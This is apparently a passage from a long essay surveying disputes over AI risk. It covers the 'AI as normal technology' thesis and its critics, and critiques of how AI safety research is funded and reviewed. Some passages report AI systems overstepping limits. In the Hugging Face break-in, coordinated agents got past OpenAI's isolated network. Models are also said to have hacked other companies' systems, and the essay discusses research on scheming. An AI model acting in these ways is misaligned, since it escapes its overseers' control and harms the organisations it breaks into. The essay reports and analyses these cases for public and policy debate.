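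Häggström's most damaging criticism is that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton dishonestly. He says they cut the last fourteen words of Hinton's remark about superintelligence and bias, in which Hinton calls for urgent action on bias. Those words contradict the portrayal of Hinton as indifferent to present harms. Torres's own remedy is also closer to Yudkowsky's than their dispute suggests. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but condemns Yudkowsky for favouring a treaty that states could enforce by military strikes. Brennan questions whether a moratorium could be enforced any other way.

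### Attempts to join the two camps

Aaronson joked in 2022 that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety "despise each other", and the response to the pause letter soon seemed to prove him right. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that some of the most deeply felt attacks on the letter came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society. They describe views on AI as plural, and the people in this section fit that description. Marcus, for example, signed the letter but also thinks that warnings of extinction have made the danger worse.

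Häggström wants the two camps to unite against accelerationists, such as Andreessen, who fear regulation more than AI. He admits that other alliances are possible. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Tegmark, although Mitchell, unlike LeCun, is not an accelerationist. Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp, though he had expected them from both.

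His peace offer is flawed in how it explains the critics' position. Because few of them argue in detail that existential risk is unreal, he infers that they lack good arguments and looks for psychological causes, including political views that can't accommodate a disaster striking rich and poor alike. He labels this as speculation, but it resembles what he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, which is explaining why opponents believe something instead of answering them. A simpler explanation is that people who think a subject is getting too much attention have a reason not to write long papers about it.

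Alexander offered a practical basis for an alliance. Two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when users were already tricking it into racist remarks and drug recipes, he wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who don't want it to kill them later have the same problem, because companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a compatible conclusion in *AI safety for everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed work on AI safety. They found that much of this work deals with practical faults in existing systems, such as how easily a malicious input can fool them. They argue that tying safety too closely to extinction shuts out researchers who do this work for other reasons, and gives people who doubt the extinction argument a reason to oppose safety measures in general.

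Richards and colleagues offer a further reason to cooperate. They think a rogue AI could harm humanity only by passing certain checkpoints, such as control of weapons or an economy that runs without people. The protections they recommend include keeping autonomous systems out of the command of nuclear weapons and teaching people to resist manipulation by machines, both of which would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived.

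The alliance is likely to strain over control of AI. The common problem Alexander identifies is that companies can't make their systems do what they want. Whittaker and Gebru are at least as worried about what the companies want. A perfectly aligned surveillance system would track people more reliably than a faulty one, and if only a few firms could build aligned AI, solving alignment might make them more powerful. Both camps can support independent inspection, liability and whistleblower protection, since these restrain companies as well as their systems. They will find it harder to agree on who should be allowed to hold and publish the most capable models.

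## Critics who accept that AI is transformative but reject extraordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly not restrict who may hold and publish the most capable models. They still see AI as transformative, and compare it to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They have since written that they would ideally have called it simply "AI as Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will spread, and do damage, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

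### Invention, products and use

Forecasts of sudden change tend to treat processes that happen at different speeds as one. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods from the building of products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Narayanan illustrated this with software in a talk at a World Bank conference. The method is the large language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes last, when custom software for each person has become ordinary.

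People may not use a new AI model even when a company makes it available to hundreds of millions of them overnight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimate they cite implies that AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Before the gains grow, people have to change their habits and organisations have to change their structure, often together with changes in the law.

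Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of why AI adoption takes so long comes from hospitals. Epic, which makes software for medical records, sold a tool to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that on data from before patients received tests or treatment, the tool did no better than a coin toss. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety concerns will keep adoption slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm, because some faults only show up in use.

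Epic has since improved the tool. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports that in a 2026 trial at several hospitals, the second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that it correctly ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 82 to 92 percent of the time. But the paper also examines 12 cases of AI in clinics and argues that good models still fail when hospitals have not settled who must act on an alert and who answers for a mistake. Clinicians then acknowledge the alerts only to dismiss them. The technical fault, on which the 2025 essay relied most, proved easier to fix than these organisational problems, which remained.

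*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts much of this and says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A change can take decades and still be unlike any before it, and electricity may be a poor guide to a technology that does people's thinking for them. This seems correct, but the speed of a change matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond to it, and most of the case for emergency measures assumes that there will be little time.

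### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how much power AI will have, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, whereas most writers on superintelligence worry about how intelligent it will become. They argue that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their brains. Since AI is one of those tools, they think any AI system should be compared with a team of people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which a system will be more intelligent than such a team.

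Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is a single scale, but they conclude, more practically, that people can grant or withhold power however intelligent a system is. A bank doesn't need to know whether a clerk is honest if no clerk can move a million pounds alone. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and wrote in 2025 that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. They treat deceptive behaviour by AI as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

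According to the reply, the comparison with a team is rigged, because it credits every improvement in AI to the humans who use it. Chess players once made the same case for teams. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a machine, which for some years beat machines alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed of calculation, whereas in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can perform, and people are already close to that limit. But speed doesn't explain everything. The reply notes that human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The mathematical problems that AI has solved in 2026 also suggest that speed isn't the whole explanation, since mathematicians had had decades to work on some of them.

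Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The reply calls both nearly falsified, which is fair for the first. It cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models had passed the median member of the public, were about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters, and would draw level by mid-2027 if the trend held. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued human debaters. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment hardly tests the prediction. The suicides that the reply links to chatbots are more relevant, but a handful of cases can't show whether a human manipulator would have been less effective.

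The Hugging Face break-in is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than either prediction. OpenAI was relying on an isolated network, the kind of outside control they recommend, and it failed. The models were also still being tested, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had written that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that society therefore has many chances to intervene in between. A regulator who inspected only products on sale would have missed this case. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that OpenAI's network had an ordinary security flaw and that ordinary defences limited the damage. Even so, their approach should now include controls inside the laboratory as well as outside it.

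### Thompson's case for extraordinary powers

The journalist Derek Thompson calls Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay one of the best things anyone has written about AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he agrees with them that new technologies normally produce bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs while creating others, and go through years of dangerous chaos before regulators catch up. He disagrees with them about danger, arguing that AI acquires abilities its makers did not foresee and that this may force governments to ban companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

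The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman had raised a milder version of this worry a year earlier, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). He agrees that AI will spread slowly but doubts that "normal" describes machines that behave so oddly. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the hidden instructions it receives with every question. Zuckerman points out that companies need such instructions because they can't program these systems in the traditional way.

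Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They point out that they never meant that slow adoption would protect anyone from criminals. A hospital must retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new AI system, but an attacker can use one the day it appears. The harm depends on whether the new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. They want governments to build that preparation across all the organisations an attacker might target, and to treat alignment and limits on the models as only part of the defence.

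They also define what they oppose. A measure is extraordinary to the extent that it

- restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially where a gentler remedy exists;
- burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse;
- goes around normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency decree.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing of models before release would rank low, and they regard US chip export controls as modest. The licensing that Bengio and colleagues want for the most capable systems would fall somewhere in the middle. It is precautionary and restricts developers, but a legislature would have to pass it.

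Their main practical argument is that controls on who has AI would not work for long. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and perhaps paid access to the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the government would end up deciding what research people may publish, and that the next powerful technology would bring the same demands. They cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an early example of such power. They argue that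 anyone who wants extraordinary measures should say where those measures would stop.

Among advocates of extraordinary controls, MIRI has published a draft treaty, and Bengio and colleagues have proposed rules that would relax if progress slowed. Bengio also regards advanced chips as a physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that export controls do little to stop people from using models that others have already trained. Training a new model depends much more on chips than copying an existing one does, so the disagreement partly depends on which of these a government is trying to prevent. Chip controls are nearly useless against criminals with existing models, but they may be the best instrument a government has for preventing the development of superintelligence.

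Even a delay of a few months can be useful. Suppose defenders need eight months to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find, and controls keep comparable models from attackers for three months. Attackers then have five months to do damage instead of eight. If better preparation cuts the repair time to three months, the same controls leave attackers no time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think early testing of models could give defenders a head start. On this reasoning, resilience makes modest controls more valuable, and the two are less opposed than they appear in the argument with Thompson.

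Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption creates the greatest difficulty for resilience. If organisations are slow to adopt anything new, they will be slow to adopt new defences, and attackers won't wait for them. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their admission that resilience requires action by far more people than restricting AI does, and he doesn't think this is its only problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it is easier to justify imposing a rule on a few AI companies than on society at large. They warn that policymakers who keep neglecting it will be driven to extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. Their case against such measures therefore depends on a programme of public investment that hardly exists yet.

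The case is also narrower than it may sound. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the case does not extend to laws against harms generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Whittaker or Gebru could therefore accept all of it and still demand strict regulation.

### The missing quadrant

On 10 November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a non-profit research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, another computer scientist. It is called STABL, for Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reduce their outlook to four theses:

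1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will.
3. Existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is only one, and resilience, the most neglected, should be central.

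STABL's founders place themselves on a chart whose vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and whose horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. People at the top left think superintelligence will overcome every bottleneck. The founders put many heads of AI companies there, including those who expect a century of progress within a few years, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, whose main plan for safety is to slow AI down. People at the bottom right treat present professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of where this leads, because they consider the cars safer than human drivers. The founders place STABL at the top right, among those who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously,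 and see few others there.

Kapoor and colleagues think the useful question about AI in medicine is how to shorten clinical trials, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. Some people predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, while others answer that trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut the search to nothing, the wait would fall only from twelve years to eight. Halving the trials as well would reduce it to four, which faster drug discovery alone could not do.

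The chart makes its authors' corner look good because both axes measure something that most people would like to think they do. It is also a little unfair to the top left. MIRI has considered bottlenecks and argues that a superintelligent system would get past them, but Kapoor and colleagues disagree.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said almost nothing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each model builds a better one. That September they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that even self-improving AI would follow the usual pattern of technology. But in a footnote to their restatement, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such improvement happened. Measuring progress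 towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda, a large change from the 2025 essay. Kapoor and colleagues also now criticise defenders of the status quo as well as believers in superintelligence. They still hold the same view of bottlenecks and still prefer resilience to control of the models.

### What the evidence of 2026 can settle

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their chief opponents on more than the argument over controls suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement between them and three *AI 2027* authors. Most of these points depend on the statement's definition of "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to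 behave as a normal technology until such systems exist. Both also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. At the time of the statement, they were still working on measures that would show earlier which future is coming.

*AI 2027* rated this more likely than not, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that this will make irrelevant Narayanan and Kapoor's list of things AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce strong AGI by itself, because such a system would have to learn from long contact with the real world.

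Both camps expected the economy to look as it does now before strong AGI, so current economic statistics can't show which is right. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace, were enjoying rising employment and pay. By Zuckerman's account, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, yet by 2025 it employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. These facts do count heavily against people who predicted mass unemployment by now.

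Both camps shared some expectations that have turned out wrong. They wrote that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, OpenAI's models had solved dozens of important open problems in mathematics. They also thought that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. But the computer scientist Diyi Yang observed in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down* that hundreds of agents coordinated over an extended period in the Hugging Face break-in. Both predictions underestimated AI, which should make everyone less confident about long timelines. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed that its models hacked into other companies' systems. Such incidents support Thompson's claim that AI surprises its makers, but also the demand for better defences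 everywhere.

Evidence on self-improvement matters most, and it is mixed. AI already does much of the programming at leading laboratories. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has written about 90 percent of its own code. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that agents now make progress on research tasks when a computer can easily check the results. But much research can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are meaningful.

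*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test of this harder kind of work. Agents produced two research papers, and human authors who had written on the same subjects reviewed them on the six-point scale that AI conferences use. The papers scored 2 and 1, a "reject" and a "strong reject". One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other, David Africa, thought the choice of experiments was bizarre. Both found the prose impenetrable. People the researchers surveyed had given the agents a 30 percent chance of a weak accept or better, so the failure was not very surprising.

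Two papers are a small sample, and leading conferences reject most human papers as well. The result shows that agents in mid-2026 lacked judgement about research, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI performs far better on checkable tasks than on others. It doesn't show that self-improvement requires that judgement. Laboratories might work much faster by automating the parts of research that a computer can check, such as making training cheaper, while people still choose the questions.

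Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI in wide use by the mid-2030s would refute their view, but finding out that way would be late and possibly dangerous. Earlier evidence against them would be agents whose open-ended research satisfied expert reviewers, followed by progress that sped up from one model to the next without waiting for data from everyday use. If instead laboratories handed nearly all their research to AI and progress hardly quickened, *AI 2027* would lose its main argument for an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that a breakthrough in AI's abilities would not count against their view, because they never predicted that abilities would stall. That is consistent, but they still need to say how fast hospitals, firms and governments would have to change before they gave up the claim that such change is slow.

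The argument over controls can be tested separately, and before the 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If chip controls or licensing stretched that gap to two or three years, restrictions would give defenders far more time than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed. If the gap stayed at a few months and hospitals and utilities still took years to improve their defences, neither restrictions nor resilience would be enough at their present strength.

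## Critics of how the organisations produce and fund knowledge

Much of the research on how AI might escape human control comes from a small field that existential-risk organisations and their donors largely built. Several scholars have criticised how this field works. Their objections would stand even if the danger of extinction were real, and would then matter more, because a government that relied on poor research could choose the wrong remedy.

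### A definition with a moral outlook inside it

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), an early criticism from within the field, Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp of CSER argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermism holds that an action's effects on the far future can outweigh everything it does for people now.

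Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's own wording. His 2013 definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. By that definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like people who died out in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many would see the two outcomes as equally bad.

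The philosopher Toby Ord uses a more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He suggests that people should first make themselves safe and then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order can't work, because nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. They also find the definition too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, because it doesn't specify how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be, before a risk counts as existential. The vagueness has already misled the public, because journalists keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for an existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

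This matters little when the feared outcome is everyone's death, which Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly every moral outlook condemns, but it matters when somebody has to judge a remedy. If permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, a permanent ban on superintelligence might be one too, and people who hold that definition will resist a ban that others would consider a small sacrifice. Cremer and Kemp noticed that writers on existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous research on viruses, yet Ord recommended research into safe advanced AI rather than a delay. They suspected the reason was that advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future these writers wanted, while virus experiments are not.

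Events partly contradict that suspicion. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute now want to stop superintelligence, so the outlook evidently doesn't commit people to building it. Bostrom's 2026 paper against long delays fits the suspicion better, although it considers only people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp also call the field unrepresentative, but their evidence for this is uneven. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90 percent of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association were men, which is weak evidence of who worked at Cambridge 14 years later. The field's geography and its growing access to power are better evidence. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential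 risks, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, was passing the researchers' advice to the British government.

An organisation that asks governments to bind everyone has a weaker defence for employing an unrepresentative staff than a charity that spends its own money. The charity's defenders can fairly answer that every cause has unusual champions, and that nobody expects an animal charity to employ a cross-section of the public. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could kill people, which researchers can do as ordinary risk analysis, from the question of which futures are worth having. They want the public to deliberate on which futures are worth having and which risks to accept.

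### How the field received the paper

Cremer described the draft's history in a post, also called *Democratising Risk*, on the effective altruism movement's forum. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. By her account, she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers told them that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop publication. Often these were senior scholars who feared offending donors such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the two in private but did not want to be associated with the argument.

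Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, and several funders quickly wrote that it wasn't. MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to pay for similar criticism. Another respondent wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of a third fund said it would like to finance critiques. These public assurances have some value because anyone could later hold the funders to them. But scholars who expect punishment will keep quiet even if no funder ever punishes anyone. Cremer's account is good evidence that scholars expected punishment, but it does not show that any funder retaliated.

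One reader thought the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and never dealt with how future generations could take part in a democratic decision. Another objected to its remark that some people might not mind a future without industry, and put child and infant mortality in such a world at 48.6 percent. The first reader also argued that funders have a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Several people objected strongly, and one said this was exactly the dictatorial role for donors that Cremer and Kemp had warned about.

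The paper did not disappear. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

### A community that trains its own experts

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, wanted to learn how the field recruits people and keeps its ideas in circulation. She took her question from the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed AI researchers in the 1980s and asked what they thought they were doing when they did AI. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed then worked, her collaborators were Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried was giving money to effective altruist causes.

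The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describes AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge and whose claimed expertise gives them influence on policy. Ahmed and her colleagues analysed four parts of its culture: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and chooses a career in AI to reduce its risks. The student builds language models at work and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. A forecast that superintelligence is near might recruit such a student, who might later write forecasts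 for others.

In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says most of the people she has interviewed are earnest, and many mainly want a place to discuss their worries about AI without ridicule. Some wear effective altruist clothing but insist they aren't effective altruists. She worries more about the AI safety community's own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, which produce figures on how many people fear AI and pass them to journalists and policymakers.

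The main funder describes its own work in similar terms, though with pride. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains that the team exists to increase the number of talented people trying to prevent global catastrophes. It has funded training programmes, the career adviser 80,000 Hours, conferences and university groups, so one donor has paid for almost every stage of the imaginary student's path.

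Other disciplines also recruit students, award prizes and have favourite books, so none of this shows that the community's beliefs are false. Ahmed's critics could also question the independence of her own paper, which appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. The editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had wanted a "supportive" form of peer review, and that contributors had reviewed one another. They wanted this because earlier reviewers had told some contributors that their work was too negative about the AI community. But here too, people who shared a research outlook were checking one another's work.

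Ahmed's most specific complaint is about openness about funding. Hendrix asked her whether AI safety had disclosures like those expected of tobacco-funded research. She said that she and her colleagues had seen the opposite, with people on the forums advising one another to leave out or play down a project's link to effective altruism. Hiding a funder makes a study harder for readers to judge, however good it is. Ahmed also said that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to buy time off teaching without looking into the ideas behind the funding.

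### Who checks the results

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that much safety research appears first on LessWrong or on preprint sites, without peer review. Researchers can join the more selective Alignment Forum only after earning the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023 Krueger, who had suggested the Statement on AI Risk, listed the reasons he had heard for avoiding ordinary conferences. People said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, or were too busy.

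The best argument for this system is that it is fast. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. These are good reasons to publish before review, but outsiders can still examine the work afterwards, and a researcher who expects superintelligence within two years has the most to lose from relying on a mistake.

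Transformer quotes researchers who see a particular danger in work on "scheming", meaning AI that secretly pursues its own aims. They compare this work to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when a close group of enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers want more careful claims about scheming because they take it seriously. They point out that a small, overlapping group of people writes most of the papers, and that people who already expect rogue AI may be too quick to see it.

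In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University proposes a code to correct such faults. He finds five gaps between ordinary AI research and what a claim of safety requires. Researchers report average performance when they should look for the worst case. They release too little of their evidence, seldom have it independently checked, say too little about what they don't know, and work in a culture that rewards agreement more than finding faults.

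The code has eight principles. Under them, researchers would:

- register their plans in advance and release data and code;
- publish failures as well as successes, and name their funders;
- make no claim stronger than the evidence;
- commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim;
- maintain their datasets and models for others to use;
- publish criticism alongside the paper;
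- keep an up-to-date register of uncertainties;
- label conjecture as conjecture.

Some information about dangerous AI is too hazardous to release. The code lets researchers withhold it if they list and justify each item they withhold, explain how others might get access, and state when they will reconsider. This would address one of Cremer's complaints, that effective altruists classify too much information as hazardous.

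Navaie has tried a simple version of the test on ten alignment papers. Nine had a serious discussion of limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and one released enough material for outsiders to examine. None cited an independent check of its central claim. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, about one in 18 random samples of ten would contain none that did, so the practice is probably uncommon. But the test misses the most common kind of replication, which is carried out after a paper is published and so can hardly be cited in it. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from other AI research, where he says replication is also rare. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

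The code would help most with hidden funding and unchecked results, and less with the problem in research on scheming. Navaie wants readers to treat every claim that a system is safe as false, because a false assurance could be catastrophic. The critics of scheming research worry about the opposite error, declaring a system dangerous on weak evidence. The principles on proportionate claims and on conjecture cover both errors, but the code places the heaviest burden of proof on claims of safety. Replication standards also can't settle Cremer and Kemp's question of whose idea of a good future counts.

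### A few donors

Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants from its public database on 1 December 2021. Transformer gives a more recent figure for a foundation that is also Transformer's main funder.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Risks from AI, not all of them existential | $196 million | Up to December 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | Biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million | Up to December 2021 |
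| Open Philanthropy | Other projects on global catastrophic risks | $37 million | Up to December 2021 |
| Coefficient Giving | "Navigating transformative AI" | More than $205 million | Since January 2024 |

The foundation has spent more on AI since January 2024 than it did in all the years up to the end of 2021, if the two spending categories are roughly the same. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

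The Future of Life Institute depends on different donors. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told Brownell for *Doom, Inc* (2023) that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. After an early gift from Musk, its main donor was Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The field therefore has several very large donors, but a researcher who has offended one may have few others to ask.

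Money and personal ties also overlap. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, grew out of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Transformer reports that he went on to head safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally handle such conflicts in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily confirm this, which is the usual argument for keeping evaluators and funders apart.

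Defenders of the funding reply that it supported work nobody else would pay for. Effective altruists choose causes partly by how neglected they are, federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, and until recently most academics thought the subject very strange. Ahmed answers that the subject is no longer neglected and that the community should say what it will do with its power. Both have a point, because safety was still a tiny share of AI research when Bengio and colleagues estimated it, but it is now well funded compared with social research on technology. Critics who study present harms also have funding, as the foundations' pledge of more than $200 million in 2023 shows.

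### From a grant to a desk in the Senate

Fellowships are the clearest documented link between these donors and government. Brownell reported in November 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and in government departments. Two private donors were thus funding, through one foundation, people who worked for legislators who were deciding what to do about AI. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist charities spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He gave the figure in conversation, so it may be approximate.

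Scientific societies have also long paid for fellows in Congress, and an understaffed office may welcome anyone who understands the technology. These fellowships are unusual because so much of the money comes from donors with a definite view of what the greatest danger is. But a fellow's salary is evidence only that the fellow was present. To show influence on a law, an investigator would need to find a fellow's proposal in the text and have good reason to think that the office would otherwise have written something else.

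The donors also pay for advocacy outside government, and Brownell traced one case. In 2022 Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian campaigner, received grants of $87,000 and $17,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy helps to finance. The money helped him start AI Governance and Safety Canada, and in October 2023 he addressed a rally attended by about 20 people on Parliament Hill in Ottawa.

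Ahmed thinks the money also shapes journalism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says charities place fellows in major newsrooms, and about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She suspects that the fellowships spread an ideology. Transformer is a counterexample, since it discloses its funder and has published one of the fullest criticisms of the field that funder supports.

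### The political campaign against effective altruism

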